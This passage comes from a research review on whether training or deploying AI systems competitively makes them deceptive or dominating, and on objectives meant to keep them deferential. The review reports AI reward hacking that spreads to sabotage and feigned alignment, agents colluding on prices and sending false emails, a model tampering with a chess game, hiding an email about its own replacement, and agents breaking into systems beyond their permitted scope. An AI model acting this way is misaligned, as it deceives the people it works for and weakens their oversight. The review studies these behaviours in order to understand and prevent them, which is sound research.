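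One model plays both sides, so the reward needs an adjustment. Going first is an advantage in tic-tac-toe, and without a correction, training would give the first player credit for its position. Liu and colleagues keep a running average b of the reward for each role in each game, and train on the difference,

A = R − b,

where R is the result of the game. If the first player averages +0.3 and the second −0.3, a draw counts as −0.3 for the first and +0.3 for the second. Without this correction, the models gradually stopped writing out any reasoning, and their scores on other tasks fell.

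Training Qwen3-4B to play three games raised its average score on eight tests of mathematics and general reasoning from 34.0 to 44.5 percent, although the games contained none of the test material. Fine-tuning the same model on 25,000 games played by a stronger model raised the average to only 39.7 percent. The models showed some of the same habits in games and in mathematics. For instance, late in training they worked through separate cases in 72 percent of games and 71 percent of mathematics solutions.

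This transfer is much stronger than Baker and colleagues found after hide-and-seek. The starting point may be part of the reason, because a language model has already learned a lot of mathematics and may only need more training to use it. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which its developers had already trained to follow instructions, improved by only 2 points.

*GAMESMITH* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) expanded the approach to 29 families of games, 26 of them written by a language model. To check that a new game worked as intended, the researchers had a second model program it independently from the same rules, and they rejected the game if the two versions ever produced different results.

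The models first learned to imitate a larger model's games, then trained by self-play. For Qwen3-4B, imitation raised the average on 13 reasoning tests from 45.5 to 62.5 percent and self-play raised it to 64.9, so most of the gain came from copying a stronger player's reasoning. Self-play added between 0.3 and 2.8 points for the other three models.

Li and colleagues also included a comparison that most of the other studies lack. They had the same larger model solve non-game reasoning problems and trained on an equal amount of that material.

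| Model | Before training | Imitating solutions to non-game problems | Imitating play in the new games |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-4B | 45.5% | 60.8% | 62.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 53.5% | 67.2% | 70.3% |
| Mistral-Nemo | 43.1% | 53.7% | 47.9% |
| GLM-4-9B | 54.3% | 61.8% | 65.1% |

Training on games produced better results than training on material without an opponent for three of the models and worse results for the fourth. The advantage for those three was 1.7 to 3.3 points, so material without an opponent could produce most of the improvement.

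These models would be excellent for testing the claim that a drive to win carries over beyond the contest, but the main results of both studies cover reasoning and success at games, not misaligned behaviour. Liu and colleagues did test their models on a game called Truth and Deception, where the share of wins against a fixed opponent rose from 49.6 to 84.0 percent after training on all three games. Training on tic-tac-toe alone raised it to 79.9 percent. Since tic-tac-toe doesn't teach lying, the improvement probably reflects better reasoning in general. Skill at a game of deception is also different from a tendency to deceive people who haven't agreed to play one.

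So zero-sum training can give a language model skills that carry over to other tasks, but it is unknown whether it also gives the model a motive that carries over. Researchers could find out fairly cheaply by testing these models in MACHIAVELLI's text adventures or as bargainers, and comparing them with models that have similar reasoning scores but were trained on non-game problems.

### How cheating in one task can spread

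The best evidence on whether bad conduct spreads comes from a study of reward hacking in programming, published by Anthropic in November 2025, in which the model had no opponent. Researchers gave a model documents that described ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it by reinforcement learning on real coding exercises where they knew the cheats would work. One cheat made the program stop early with a success signal, so it appeared to pass every test.

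The model learned to cheat, and at about the same point it began to behave worse in tests unrelated to passing exercises. It reasoned about harmful goals, cooperated with fictional criminals and pretended to share its developers' aims. When the researchers asked it to help with a project on detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the code in about 12 percent of attempts. Nobody had trained it to do any of this. After standard safety training on ordinary conversations, it behaved well in conversations but still misbehaved in some tasks where it acted as an agent.

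The researchers then changed only how they introduced the exercises. One version told the model that cheating was acceptable in this setting and would help the researchers understand the exercises. The model cheated just as much, but most of the wider misaligned behaviour disappeared. Their explanation is that a model learns from its training text to associate cheating with other kinds of bad conduct, and that permission to cheat breaks this association. Without permission, rewarding the model for something it has reason to regard as wrong would also strengthen the other bad conduct.

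On this account, rewarding a model for winning is more dangerous in some contests than in others. Bluffing is part of poker, so a model that wins by bluffing needn't learn that it is the kind of system that deceives people. But a salesperson who invents a product's features is breaking a rule. El and Zou's models were instructed to be truthful, but their training favoured some messages that weren't. If Anthropic's explanation is right, this is more worrying than rewarding a bluff in poker, because the model learns to win by doing what its instructions forbid. El and Zou tested their models only on the tasks the models were trained for, so they would not have seen changes in behaviour elsewhere.

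Permitting misconduct during training is a limited remedy. A model permitted to deceive customers in training may go on deceiving them, even if it behaves well elsewhere. Developers also have to know in advance which forms of cheating a contest will reward, and the researchers who ran the hide-and-seek experiment did not predict their agents' last two strategies. Penalising misconduct, as the Gran Turismo researchers did with collisions, avoids the first problem but requires someone to detect the misconduct.

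Anthropic's model cheated on a test and had no opponent, so applying the result to competition is an inference. A direct experiment would train two copies of the same model to win the same contest. One copy would be told that deception is a legitimate move, and the other that it is forbidden, even though it would still help the model win. Researchers would then compare how each copy treats people outside the contest.

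## Observation: models and algorithms placed in competition

Most of the models in those experiments were trained for the contest or revised their own instructions to win it. Businesses often skip both steps and simply tell a general-purpose model to make money in a market with other firms' models. Observing such systems shows how competition can affect a model's behavior, but not what training it to compete would add.

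### A year of rival vending machines

Vending-Bench Arena is a simulated market maintained by the company Andon Labs. Usually four agents each run a vending machine business at the same location for a simulated year. Each starts with $500, pays a $2 daily fee, and drops out after ten days in a row without paying. The agents compete for the same customers, and each agent's score is its own profit. They buy stock, set their own prices, and can see each other's prices and stock. They can also send each other money, goods and private emails.

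*Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (Li, Acquisti and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,583 emails between agents from 20 of these one-year runs, which involved 13 models. The agents had instructions to run their businesses profitably, but none about honesty, collusion or competition.

The researchers counted an email as misaligned if it contained a threat, a move towards fixing prices or dividing up customers, manipulation such as false urgency, or a false factual claim. They didn't count ordinary price cuts or joining with a rival to place a bigger order with a supplier. In one misaligned email, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 told a rival running on Gemini 3 Pro that several operators had been discussing their prices, and suggested that they all charge $2.50 for standard items and $3.00 for water.

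The classification had three stages:

1. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, put each email into a category. The researchers hid which models had sent and received it.
2. The same model listed the checkable claims in the email, such as a claim to have paid for a delivery, and ordinary code compared them with the simulator's records. If a claim was materially false, the email counted as misaligned whatever the first stage had decided.
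3. The model read a summary of the sender's reasoning just before it sent the email, and looked for a deliberate intention to mislead.

By this method, 12.6 percent of the emails were misaligned. Every run had some, and so did 59 of the 79 businesses. When the researchers repeated the whole process with two other models as judges, the rates were 11.5 and 10.4 percent, a smaller difference than the choice of definition makes.

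| What counts as misaligned | Share of emails |
| --- | --- |
| Anything that at least one of the three judges flagged | 16.6% |
| Anything that the first judge flagged | 12.6% |
| The same, without false claims whose audited reasoning showed no intent | 7.5% |
| Only what all three judges flagged | 7.4% |
| Only threats, collusion and manipulation | 4.4% |

The judges may also have missed many misaligned emails. One researcher labelled 50 emails by hand, and the reported accuracy implies that the first stage caught only four of the seven the researcher considered misaligned. Seven emails are too few to correct the overall rate with any confidence.

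### Lies, mistakes and bad company

About 65 percent of the misaligned emails contained false factual claims, but it is unclear how many of these were lies. Most of the false claims were about supposed past events, usually payments. Agents could check their payments in their bank records, and they had looked at those records in the simulated day before 73 percent of the false payment claims. But among 131 emails with false claims for which the agent's reasoning was available, the first judge found none in which the agent had stated an intention to mislead. The other two judges found four and five in slightly smaller sets.

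The reasoning summaries are incomplete, so they can't show that the agents were innocent. Li and colleagues also point out that when agents promised to send money or goods, they kept 57 percent of the promises made in misaligned emails, compared with 32 percent of those made in neutral ones. This suggests that the agents could act on what they wrote. It doesn't rule out mistakes about the past, because an agent that keeps a promise can still misremember an earlier payment.

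The evidence of intent is stronger for the other kinds of misaligned email, most of which involved collusion. The first judge could read the senders' reasoning for 87 of these and found an explicit intention in 33. It also found 69 emails that looked harmless but whose senders' reasoning showed they were knowingly misrepresenting something. So the 12.6 percent probably includes many honest errors, but some agents chose to mislead or collude without anyone suggesting it.

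The odds that an agent would send a misaligned email were 1.65 times as high if at least one of the last five emails from the same rival had been misaligned. For example, a 10 percent chance would become about 15.5 percent. The link remained when the researchers compared each agent only with itself, although the ratio fell to 1.42. Agents may be copying bad conduct, but a dispute over a missing delivery could also lead both sides to make false claims.

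Low stock raised the odds by a similar factor, 1.58. This resembles the Gathering experiment, where agents attacked more when apples were scarce, but the evidence is weaker. With either of the other judges, the odds ratio fell to between 1.3 and 1.4 and was no longer statistically significant. Falling revenue had no detectable effect, though the researchers could test this on only 196 emails.

The odds of a misaligned email fell by about a tenth every 30 days. The researchers had expected conduct to get worse towards the end of the year, when an agent has less to lose from a bad reputation. Bankruptcies may have removed some of the worst offenders, but they can't fully explain the drop, because the odds also fell for individual agents.

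### Stronger models did not exploit weaker ones

Li and colleagues ranked 12 of the models by the profit they made running a vending business without competitors. A model's rank had almost no correlation with how often it sent misaligned emails (−0.07 on a scale from −1 to 1). Stronger models were also no more likely to send such emails to weaker ones.

This counts against one version of the claim, that a competitive setting is enough to make a more capable system exploit less capable ones. The agents differed in ability and had a motive and many opportunities to exploit each other. The result also conflicts with the 2025 survey *AI Deception*, which describes deception as growing with capability. The evidence fits better with the survey's other prediction, that capable systems with an incentive to deceive "inevitably" do so when circumstances trigger it. Every model sent at least one misaligned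 email in half or more of its runs, though some of those emails may have contained only mistakes.

The models also earned less in competition, with the largest falls among the leading models. On average, the 12 models made $1,447 in the Arena and $3,076 when they had the market to themselves.

The result is weak evidence about a system far more capable than everyone else. The models were all advanced and from about the same period, and the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a moderate effect in either direction. The test also covered only emails, so it would have missed an agent that ruined its rivals through better pricing. The firmest predictions of power-seeking theory apply to systems already close to absolute power, and none of these agents was close to it.

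The study also can't show how much of the misconduct came from competition, because the single-agent version has no rivals to email and the researchers didn't test a version in which the agents shared their profits. El and Zou found more false claims after training models to please an audience, but the Arena shows that false claims can be common without such training.

### Cheating to win

In early 2025, Palisade Research, which studies risks from AI, told seven language models to win at chess against Stockfish, a program too strong for any of them to beat honestly. TIME reported that OpenAI's o1-preview tried to tamper with the game in 37 percent of trials and succeeded in 6 percent. DeepSeek R1 tried in 11 percent and never succeeded. None of the other five models tried without a hint from the researchers. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which were slightly older, tried when prompted, while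 OpenAI's newer o1 and o3-mini did not tamper with the game at all.

In one trial, o1-preview wrote that its task was to win, "not necessarily to win fairly in a chess game", and chose the reading that allowed it to cheat. But it had been given an impossible task, so the rate at which it cheated is a poor guide to how often it would cheat in a game it might win.

The rates are also approximate because companies change their models without notice. o1-preview cheated more often in preliminary tests than in the final study, possibly because OpenAI had tightened its safeguards. Xataka On's *A Pair of AI Models Purportedly Acquired Consciousness and Cheated at Chess* reports that critics challenged the researchers' conclusions almost immediately. Another researcher observed similar behaviour in tic-tac-toe.

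Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, considered these games too artificial and built eight other settings. In one, a model recording sales on the last day of a quarter can meet its quota only by including an invalid sale, such as a colleague's. In another, a model decides which emails its user should read, and one email recommends replacing the model with a better assistant. The researchers compared how often the model hid this email with how often it hid one about replacing a different product.

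All the leading models the researchers tested exploited their instructions at least sometimes in most settings. The sales quota setting had one of the highest rates of exploitation, but the email about a rival assistant did not. When the researchers explicitly told models not to exploit particular features of a task, the models did so much less often but didn't stop completely.

The study also compared four pairs of models, each with one model from before and one from after training that rewards reasoning its way to a good result. Exploitation was more common after training in every pair, with relative increases of 32 to 170 percent. All of this training included mathematics and programming problems, which have no opponent. Part of the increase may reflect greater ability, because some of the earlier models couldn't get far enough in the harder tasks to cheat. Still, the comparison suggests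 that a model can become more willing to cheat for a win without training against a rival.

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating for cybersecurity skills exceeded their permitted scope and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) that the agents' main motive seemed to be to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers.

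### AI against champion debaters and professional fundraisers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* used people as both opponents and judges, whereas the Arena and the chess test used them as neither. It reports four experiments from October 2025 to May 2026. In the first three, participants rated a political position on a 100-point scale before and after discussing it by text, as in Hackenburg and colleagues' earlier experiments. But here their partner was either a person or an AI, and they weren't told which. The AI was one of several leading general-purpose models, prompted to persuade through information.

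To find people who could win, the researchers held a tournament with 1,154 entrants and kept roughly the top tenth. They also recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, who chose the topics and were each paid for about eight hours of research. Top prizes were £1,000. The table gives the change in participants' ratings compared with a conversation about something unrelated.

| Human persuaders | Effect of the humans, in points | AI's lead, in points |
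| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best tournament entrants | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The coaching took about eight hours. The debaters could practise against the AI, read its instructions, and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. They started using more facts, but their improvement of about 1 point was not statistically significant. Go players did improve after they began studying with superhuman programs, but they had years to do it.

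The debaters' main disadvantage was speed. They took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI produced 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. The limit also cut its checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to 12. So the AI surpassed the best people available at changing minds by text, but mostly because it could supply more material. There's little sign that it argued in a style that people can't match.

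That advantage doesn't depend on the claims being true. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants who heard more false claims were hardly more likely to think their partner had made things up.

In the fourth experiment, the AI competed with 18 canvassers from a company that had raised money for Save the Children for seven years. Participants could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. The canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence compared with an unrelated conversation, and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence.

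Most of the effects didn't last. The researchers contacted participants again in September 2026. Among those from the first three experiments who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. The AI's effect on donations had also disappeared. Repeated conversations might have a more lasting effect, but the study didn't test them.

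This is good evidence for the first step of the claim, and it concerns a skill that matters much more outside games than chess does. It is much weaker evidence that AI could control people. The participants had agreed to talk to a stranger and could leave after two exchanges, and the largest sum at stake was £1. The AI was also working for the researchers, who point out that in real campaigns power might go to whoever can afford the best persuasive AI, or to the companies that decide which positions their models will argue for.

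### Pricing algorithms that learn not to compete

Competing systems can also harm people by ceasing to compete. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, simulated markets in which simple learning programs set prices. Each program tried to maximise its own firm's profit over time. It kept a table of estimates, Q(s, a), of the total future profit from charging price a after the recent prices s. After each round, it updated one entry:

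Qₜ₊₁(s, a) = (1 − α) Qₜ(s, a) + α [r + δ max Qₜ(s′, a′)].

Here r is the profit the program has just made, s′ is the new situation, and the maximum is over the prices a′ it could charge next. The learning rate α sets how far the estimate moves, and δ is the weight on future profit. Suppose the current estimate is 100, the latest profit is 10, and the highest estimate for the new situation is 110. With α = 0.1 and δ = 0.95, the new estimate is 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × (10 + 104.5), or about 101.5. The program usually charged the price with the highest estimate, but sometimes tried a random one.

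The programs started with no information about the market, had no instructions to collude and couldn't communicate. They nevertheless learned to charge prices well above the competitive level, though usually somewhat below what a monopoly would charge. If one program cut its price, the other punished it with low prices for a while, then both gradually went back to high ones.

A small example shows why this works. Suppose two firms can each charge a high or a low price, and the first firm's profits are as follows (the rival's position is the same):

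| | Rival charges high | Rival charges low |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Firm charges high | 10 | 4 |
| Firm charges low | 15 | 6 |

If two firms both charge high prices, a firm that undercuts its rival earns an extra 5 for one round. If the rival then charges the low price for two rounds, the firm makes 6 instead of 10 in each and loses 8 over those two rounds. So undercutting doesn't pay if future profit counts for nearly as much as present profit.

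A truly competitive objective, such as each program's own profit minus its rival's, would end this arrangement. Each program would score 0 if both set high prices or both set low ones, but 15 − 4 = 11 if it undercut the other. Punishment would no longer work, because the programs would have no shared gain to lose. Customers would be better off with programs rewarded only for beating each other, at least until one firm drove the other out of business. But firms want profit, so they have little reason to choose that objective.

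Collusion weakened as the number of firms rose but remained substantial with three or four. The programs' learning time raises a larger doubt, since they typically needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to settle. If firms changed their prices once an hour, 300,000 rounds would take 34 years. But Calvano and colleagues chose programs that learn slowly, and the programs' prices began to rise long before they settled.

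Data from German petrol stations suggest that something similar happens in real markets. Pricing software became widely available in Germany in 2017, but there is no record of which stations used it, so *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) identified likely users from abrupt changes in how stations set prices. Because stations that adopt software may differ from others in ways that also affect profits, the paper used adoption decisions by the brands' headquarters to help isolate the software's effect.

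In an earlier working paper by Assad, adopting the software raised profit margins by 9 percent, but only at stations with local competitors. In areas with exactly two stations, margins didn't change if one adopted the software and rose by 28 percent if both did. (A 28 percent rise in a margin of 10 cents a litre would add less than 3 cents to the price.) If the software had merely been better at estimating what drivers would pay, stations without competitors should have gained too. The pattern therefore fits reduced competition better, although it doesn't show how the software may have reduced competition or whether anyone intended that.

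Real competitors often use different software, which may protect customers. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) had agents based on the language model DeepSeek-R1 set prices in a repeated market. They made some agents patient, by instructing them to maximise profit over a long period, and others short-sighted. In one test, they also gave one agent less information about its rival's past prices.

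| Competitors | Price above the competitive level |
| --- | --- |
| Two short-sighted agents | About 0% |
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient and one short-sighted agent | 10% |
| Two agents with unequal information | 7% |
| A patient agent and a program like Calvano and colleagues' | 2% or 8% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |
| A larger and a smaller model, both patient | 21% |

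The patient agents' written explanations emphasized avoiding price wars. This was harder with a short-sighted partner, which gave too little weight to later punishment, and with a less informed agent, which couldn't reliably detect when its rival had undercut it. The older kind of program apparently couldn't interpret the language model's signals of cooperation. In the table, the lower figure for that pairing is for a program that had stopped learning, and the higher figure is for one that was still adapting.

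Three agents ended up with higher prices than two, so adding competitors didn't always help customers. Five agents never reached stable collusion during the experiment. These were all simulated markets with simple rules, but the results suggest that a market is riskier for customers when every firm buys the same pricing agent than when firms use different ones.

A difference in capability between the models gave customers almost no protection from high prices. When Keppo and colleagues paired a larger model with one less than half its size, the larger one set a high price and the smaller one followed. The pair took longer to settle on prices than two equal models did, but prices ended up nearly as high. Here too, the stronger system didn't undercut the weaker one, and both could earn more by keeping prices high than by competing for customers.

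## Experiments: objectives that reward helping, limits or honest argument

If competitive training makes systems deceptive or hostile, training them on a different objective should make them less so. Most studies of language models trained to win lacked the comparison group needed to test this. Some researchers instead design objectives that ought to be safe, then test whether systems trained on them still perform well.

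### A shared reward that only the person knows

In an assistance game, a person and a machine get the same reward, but only the person knows what earns it. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave a standard definition. The two players try to make this quantity as large as possible:

J(π_H, π_R) = E[Σₜ γᵗ⁻¹ R(sₜ, hₜ, rₜ; θ)].

Here π_H and π_R are the policies of the person and the machine, sₜ is the situation at time t, hₜ and rₜ are their actions, and γ is the discount rate. The symbol θ stands for what the person wants. The machine starts with a range of possibilities for θ and narrows them down by watching her.

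The machine's reward is the person's own reward, so defeating her can't raise it. The machine also doesn't adopt her desires as its own. If it learns that she wants coffee in the morning, it values coffee only as long as she wants it, because its goal is for her to get what she wants.

The shared reward also gives her a reason to teach. In one of the paper's examples, she makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, and then a robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose a staple is worth 0.51 to her and a paperclip 0.49. Two staples would be worth slightly more to her at first, but the robot would overestimate her preference and make 90 staples, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each, the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50.

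### Why uncertainty gives a reason to allow shutdown

Russell's coffee robot had a reason to disable anyone who might switch it off, because it took its reward for granted. He and his co-authors changed that assumption in *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016). A robot is considering an action worth U to a person. She knows U, which may be negative, but the robot doesn't. It can act at once, switch itself off for a reward of 0, or wait and let her decide. Its incentive to wait is

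Δ = E[π(U) U] − max(E[U], 0),

where π(U) is the probability that she lets the action go ahead.

Suppose the robot puts a 70 percent chance on the action being worth 10 and a 30 percent chance on it being worth −10. Acting at once is worth 4 on average. If the robot waits and she always decides correctly, the action goes ahead only when it is good, so waiting is worth 7 on average. Disabling its off switch would therefore lower the robot's own expected reward by 3 points.

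Now suppose she makes the wrong decision some of the time, whatever the value of U. (The paper uses a more realistic model, in which mistakes are rarer when more is at stake.)

| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Acting at once | Waiting, if she never errs | Waiting, if she errs 10% of the time | Waiting, if she errs 40% of the time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 70% | 4 | 7 | 6 | 3 |
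| 95% | 9 | 9.5 | 8.5 | 5.5 |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 9 | 6 |

With these stakes, the robot does better by waiting only if she is less likely to be wrong than it is. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that is taking a toddler to preschool and shouldn't let the child switch it off.

Assistance games might not restrain a machine that surpasses people. If the machine became better than people at judging what they want, it would lose its reason to defer to them. Defenders can reply that the machine would then be right to act on its own judgment, since this would serve people's wishes better than following their orders. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) showed in *Should Robots be Obedient?* that a robot that infers what an imperfect person wants can always do better than one that follows her orders literally, but they still suggested that robots should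 err on the side of obedience.

The reply works only if the machine's confidence is justified. Designers can't solve the problem by making the machine as uncertain as possible, because a machine with no idea what people want can't choose a useful action to propose. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' calculations, extra uncertainty made the robot more willing to wait but less useful, and its usefulness fell more when it had more actions to choose from.

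### Wrong models and private information

A machine can also be confident because of a programming error. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives an example in which an action is worth 2 − 52θ to a person, and θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The action is worth either 2 or −50, while an alternative is always worth 1. One system in ten has a sign error and calculates 2 + 52θ. That system expects the action to be worth either 2 or 54, so it goes ahead even if the person orders it to shut down.

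The disaster happens in 5 percent of cases and loses the person an average of 2.5 points. Since the most anyone can gain is 2, she would be better off without the system. If programmers hard-code obedience to the shutdown order, she can request the safe alternative and shut down any system that ignores her. She then averages 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. This fix also fails if the system can avoid situations in which the shutdown button works, but programmers have to get only one small part right, instead of everything the system believes about human values.

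*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) also argues that shutdown commands should have strict priority over every other task. It questions the deeper assumption that a single precise utility function can describe what people want.

Even with a correct model and a person who never errs, waiting may not be best if each side knows something the other doesn't. In an example from Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, a person wants an AI assistant to delete some files. She knows which version of an operating system her computer runs, and the assistant knows which version its code suits. The four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs:

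| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Computer runs 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Computer runs 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the human's best choice is to refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0, for an average of 1. If the assistant runs the older code without asking and asks only about the newer code, the average is 1.75. Both prefer that plan, although the assistant sometimes acts without permission.

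If the assistant could tell her which code it had, she would run only code that fits, and they would average 2. But Garber and colleagues prove that limiting communication or giving the person more information can make the assistant defer less. This matters because a very capable system might know much that it can't easily explain. *Human Control* (2023) proves that an assistance-game agent will shut down when it should under four conditions, including that the agent knows what the person has observed.

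### Building houses with people

Researchers had long studied assistance games only in tiny worlds with a handful of possible goals. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) scaled them up to a version of the building game Minecraft with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses. A person has a plan of the house, but the assistant sees only what she does. The pair gain a point for each block either of them correctly places or removes, and lose one for each mistake.

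With a standard reinforcement learning method, the assistant learned to do almost nothing, because its early guesses were usually wrong. The researchers then extended the game-playing method AlphaZero. Their version predicts the person's goal and next actions, then searches for moves likely to help. They trained it with a simulated person that combined planning with imitation of people, much as the Diplomacy programs did.

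| Assistant | Actions the simulated person needed | Share of the house the assistant built |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 245 | None |
| Trained to imitate a human helper | 241 | 3% |
| AssistanceZero | 179 | 26% |

Sixteen people then built houses with different assistants. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1, the imitating assistant's at 1.7 and an expert human helper's at 4.0. AssistanceZero also learned from corrections. If a person removed one or two wrong blocks, it removed the other wrong ones.

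A method that produced superhuman opponents can therefore also produce a useful partner. But the researchers didn't compare AssistanceZero with an assistant trained on human approval, the usual method for chatbots, because individual moves in the building game are hard to judge. They also didn't try to switch AssistanceZero off, so the study didn't test its willingness to defer.

In one unsuccessful attempt, the researchers rewarded the assistant only for its own correct blocks, and it built slightly more. They warned that this could be dangerous, because the assistant might learn to stop the person from building so that it could place the blocks itself. Leaving the person's work out of the reward could lead the assistant to compete with her, even though the task is still to build her house.

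*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) adapts assistance games to language models that can ask users what they mean. For realism, it gives the assistant an imperfect model of its simulated users.

### Rewarding human power

An assistant could also help people without guessing their goals, by increasing their power to pursue whatever goals they have. Researchers measure this as empowerment, roughly the extent to which a person's actions determine what happens next. A common formula is

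I(A; S⁺) = H(S⁺) − H(S⁺ | A),

where A is the person's action, S⁺ is a later situation, and H measures uncertainty in bits. Suppose someone picks at random among four doors. If they lead to four different rooms, the choice carries 2 bits of empowerment, but if they all lead to the same room, it carries none. An assistant with this objective would have a reason to unlock doors for people.

Vivek Myers and co-authors turned this into a training method in 2024 and tested it with simulated people. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) applied the idea to programming assistants. A language model estimates how predictable the next stretch of code is, and the assistant learns to write the longest stretch whose combined probability stays above a threshold. Suppose the next four pieces of code have probabilities of 0.99, 0.95, 0.9 and 0.4. With a threshold of 0.8, the assistant writes the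 first three, whose combined probability is 0.85, and leaves the fourth to the programmer because it involves a real decision. In a test, 18 people preferred this assistant to a strong alternative 78 percent of the time. It made 38 percent fewer suggestions, and its acceptance rate was 31 percent higher.

Letting a programmer make her own design decisions falls far short of protecting people against domination. Empowering one person can harm another. For example, an assistant might keep a corridor clear for its user by shutting everyone else out. In 2025, Claire Yang and co-authors found that assistants in simulated worlds could greatly reduce one person's influence by empowering another. Empowering both people together reduced the problem but lowered the user's reward.

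Jobst Heitzig and Ram Potham proposed an objective in 2025 that covers everyone affected. Person h's power depends on

X_h = Σ_g V_h(g)^ζ,

where V_h(g) is the chance that the person would achieve goal g by trying, and a value of ζ above 1 favours goals that people can reach reliably. With ζ = 2, two certain goals count for 2, while four goals with an even chance each count for only 1. A simple version of the overall score is −(1/X₁ + 1/X₂ + …), which falls sharply if anyone has very little power. Two people with 4 each score −0.5, but if one has 7 and the other 1, the score is −1.14.

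A system with this objective might gather resources for itself in order to give people more options, but its score would fall if it then used those resources to control people. The harder problem is giving the system an accurate model of what each person could achieve, because a mistake in that model could be as damaging as Carey's sign error. Heitzig and Potham worked through small constructed situations and concluded only that their objective may be safer than maximising a direct measure of what people want.

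### Limiting how hard a system optimises

Other proposals keep an ordinary reward but limit how far a system can go to increase it. In 2016, Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed the quantiliser. It starts from a distribution of actions that people trust, such as what human experts would do, ranks the actions by expected reward, and picks at random from the best fraction q. If people would take action a with probability γ(a), the quantiliser takes it with probability

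P(a) ≤ γ(a)/q.

Suppose one human plan in a million is disastrous. A quantiliser that picks at random from the top 1 percent of these plans by reward chooses a disastrous one at most 1 time in 10,000, even if every disastrous plan gets a very high reward. A system that always picks the plan with the highest reward has no such limit.

The same limit excludes most moves that people would rarely consider. A person would have a 1-in-10,000 chance of playing AlphaGo's move 37, so a quantiliser with q = 1 percent would play it at most 1 percent of the time. This makes it harder for the system to surpass people, at least by means they wouldn't think of.

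Small risks also add up. If a quantiliser makes 10,000 separate choices and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is about 63 percent. Designers can apply the limit to a whole plan instead of each step, but then the system can't do better than the best plans people would produce.

In 2019, Carey tested quantilisers in two simulated control tasks and a pinball game, all with deliberately flawed rewards, and they outperformed the methods he compared them with. His analysis assumed that the human demonstrations were good enough and that the reward overstated true performance. If the reward understated it, either imitation or full optimisation offered a better guarantee.

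Google DeepMind's MONA method, which Sebastian Farquhar and co-authors published in 2025, limits how far ahead training looks. Ordinary reinforcement learning adjusts an action at step t to increase rₜ + rₜ₊₁ + rₜ₊₂ + …, the rewards from that step onwards. MONA increases only

rₜ + Aₜ,

where Aₜ is an overseer's judgement of how useful the step will be later.

Suppose a model writes tests for a program, then writes the program, and gets its final reward if the program passes. The program always passes easy tests and passes strict ones 60 percent of the time, so ordinary training favours easy tests. If the overseer gives easy tests an approval score of 0.2 and strict ones 0.9, MONA favours strict tests, because whether the program later passes doesn't affect how the model learns to write tests.

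Farquhar and co-authors tested a task like this, a loan-approval task, and a simple world in which an agent should push one box into a hole while a camera monitors completion. Ordinary training taught the agent to block the camera with a box so that it could push in more boxes. MONA largely avoided such multi-step reward hacking in all three settings. MONA-trained systems could earn less measured reward but did the intended task better.

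MONA can't prevent cheating within a single step, such as a flattering answer that wins the overseer's approval. It also discourages good plans whose early steps the overseer doesn't understand. An overseer who thought move 37 was a mistake would have trained the program not to play it. But that loss may be acceptable for a system that might use such plans against people.

### Competition in front of a judge

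A competitive objective can also serve as a safeguard. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving and co-authors proposed having AI systems debate in front of a human judge. The idea is that a false answer contains a flaw that the opponent can point out, and the judge may be able to check that flaw even if they couldn't have solved the problem. Suppose a judge working alone accepts 80 percent of correct answers and 60 percent of wrong ones. If adding a critic lowers these rates to 75 and 20 percent, training favors correct answers much more strongly.

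*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) tested this on competition-style mathematics problems. One language model learned to act as both solver and critic. A weaker model, which could solve only about two thirds of the problems itself, judged each answer by voting eight times. The solver's reward was the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's was the remaining share, apart from penalties for format and length. The researchers compared this with training the solver alone on the judge's votes, and with training it on the true answers.

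| Source of the reward | Highest accuracy on new problems |
| --- | --- |
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
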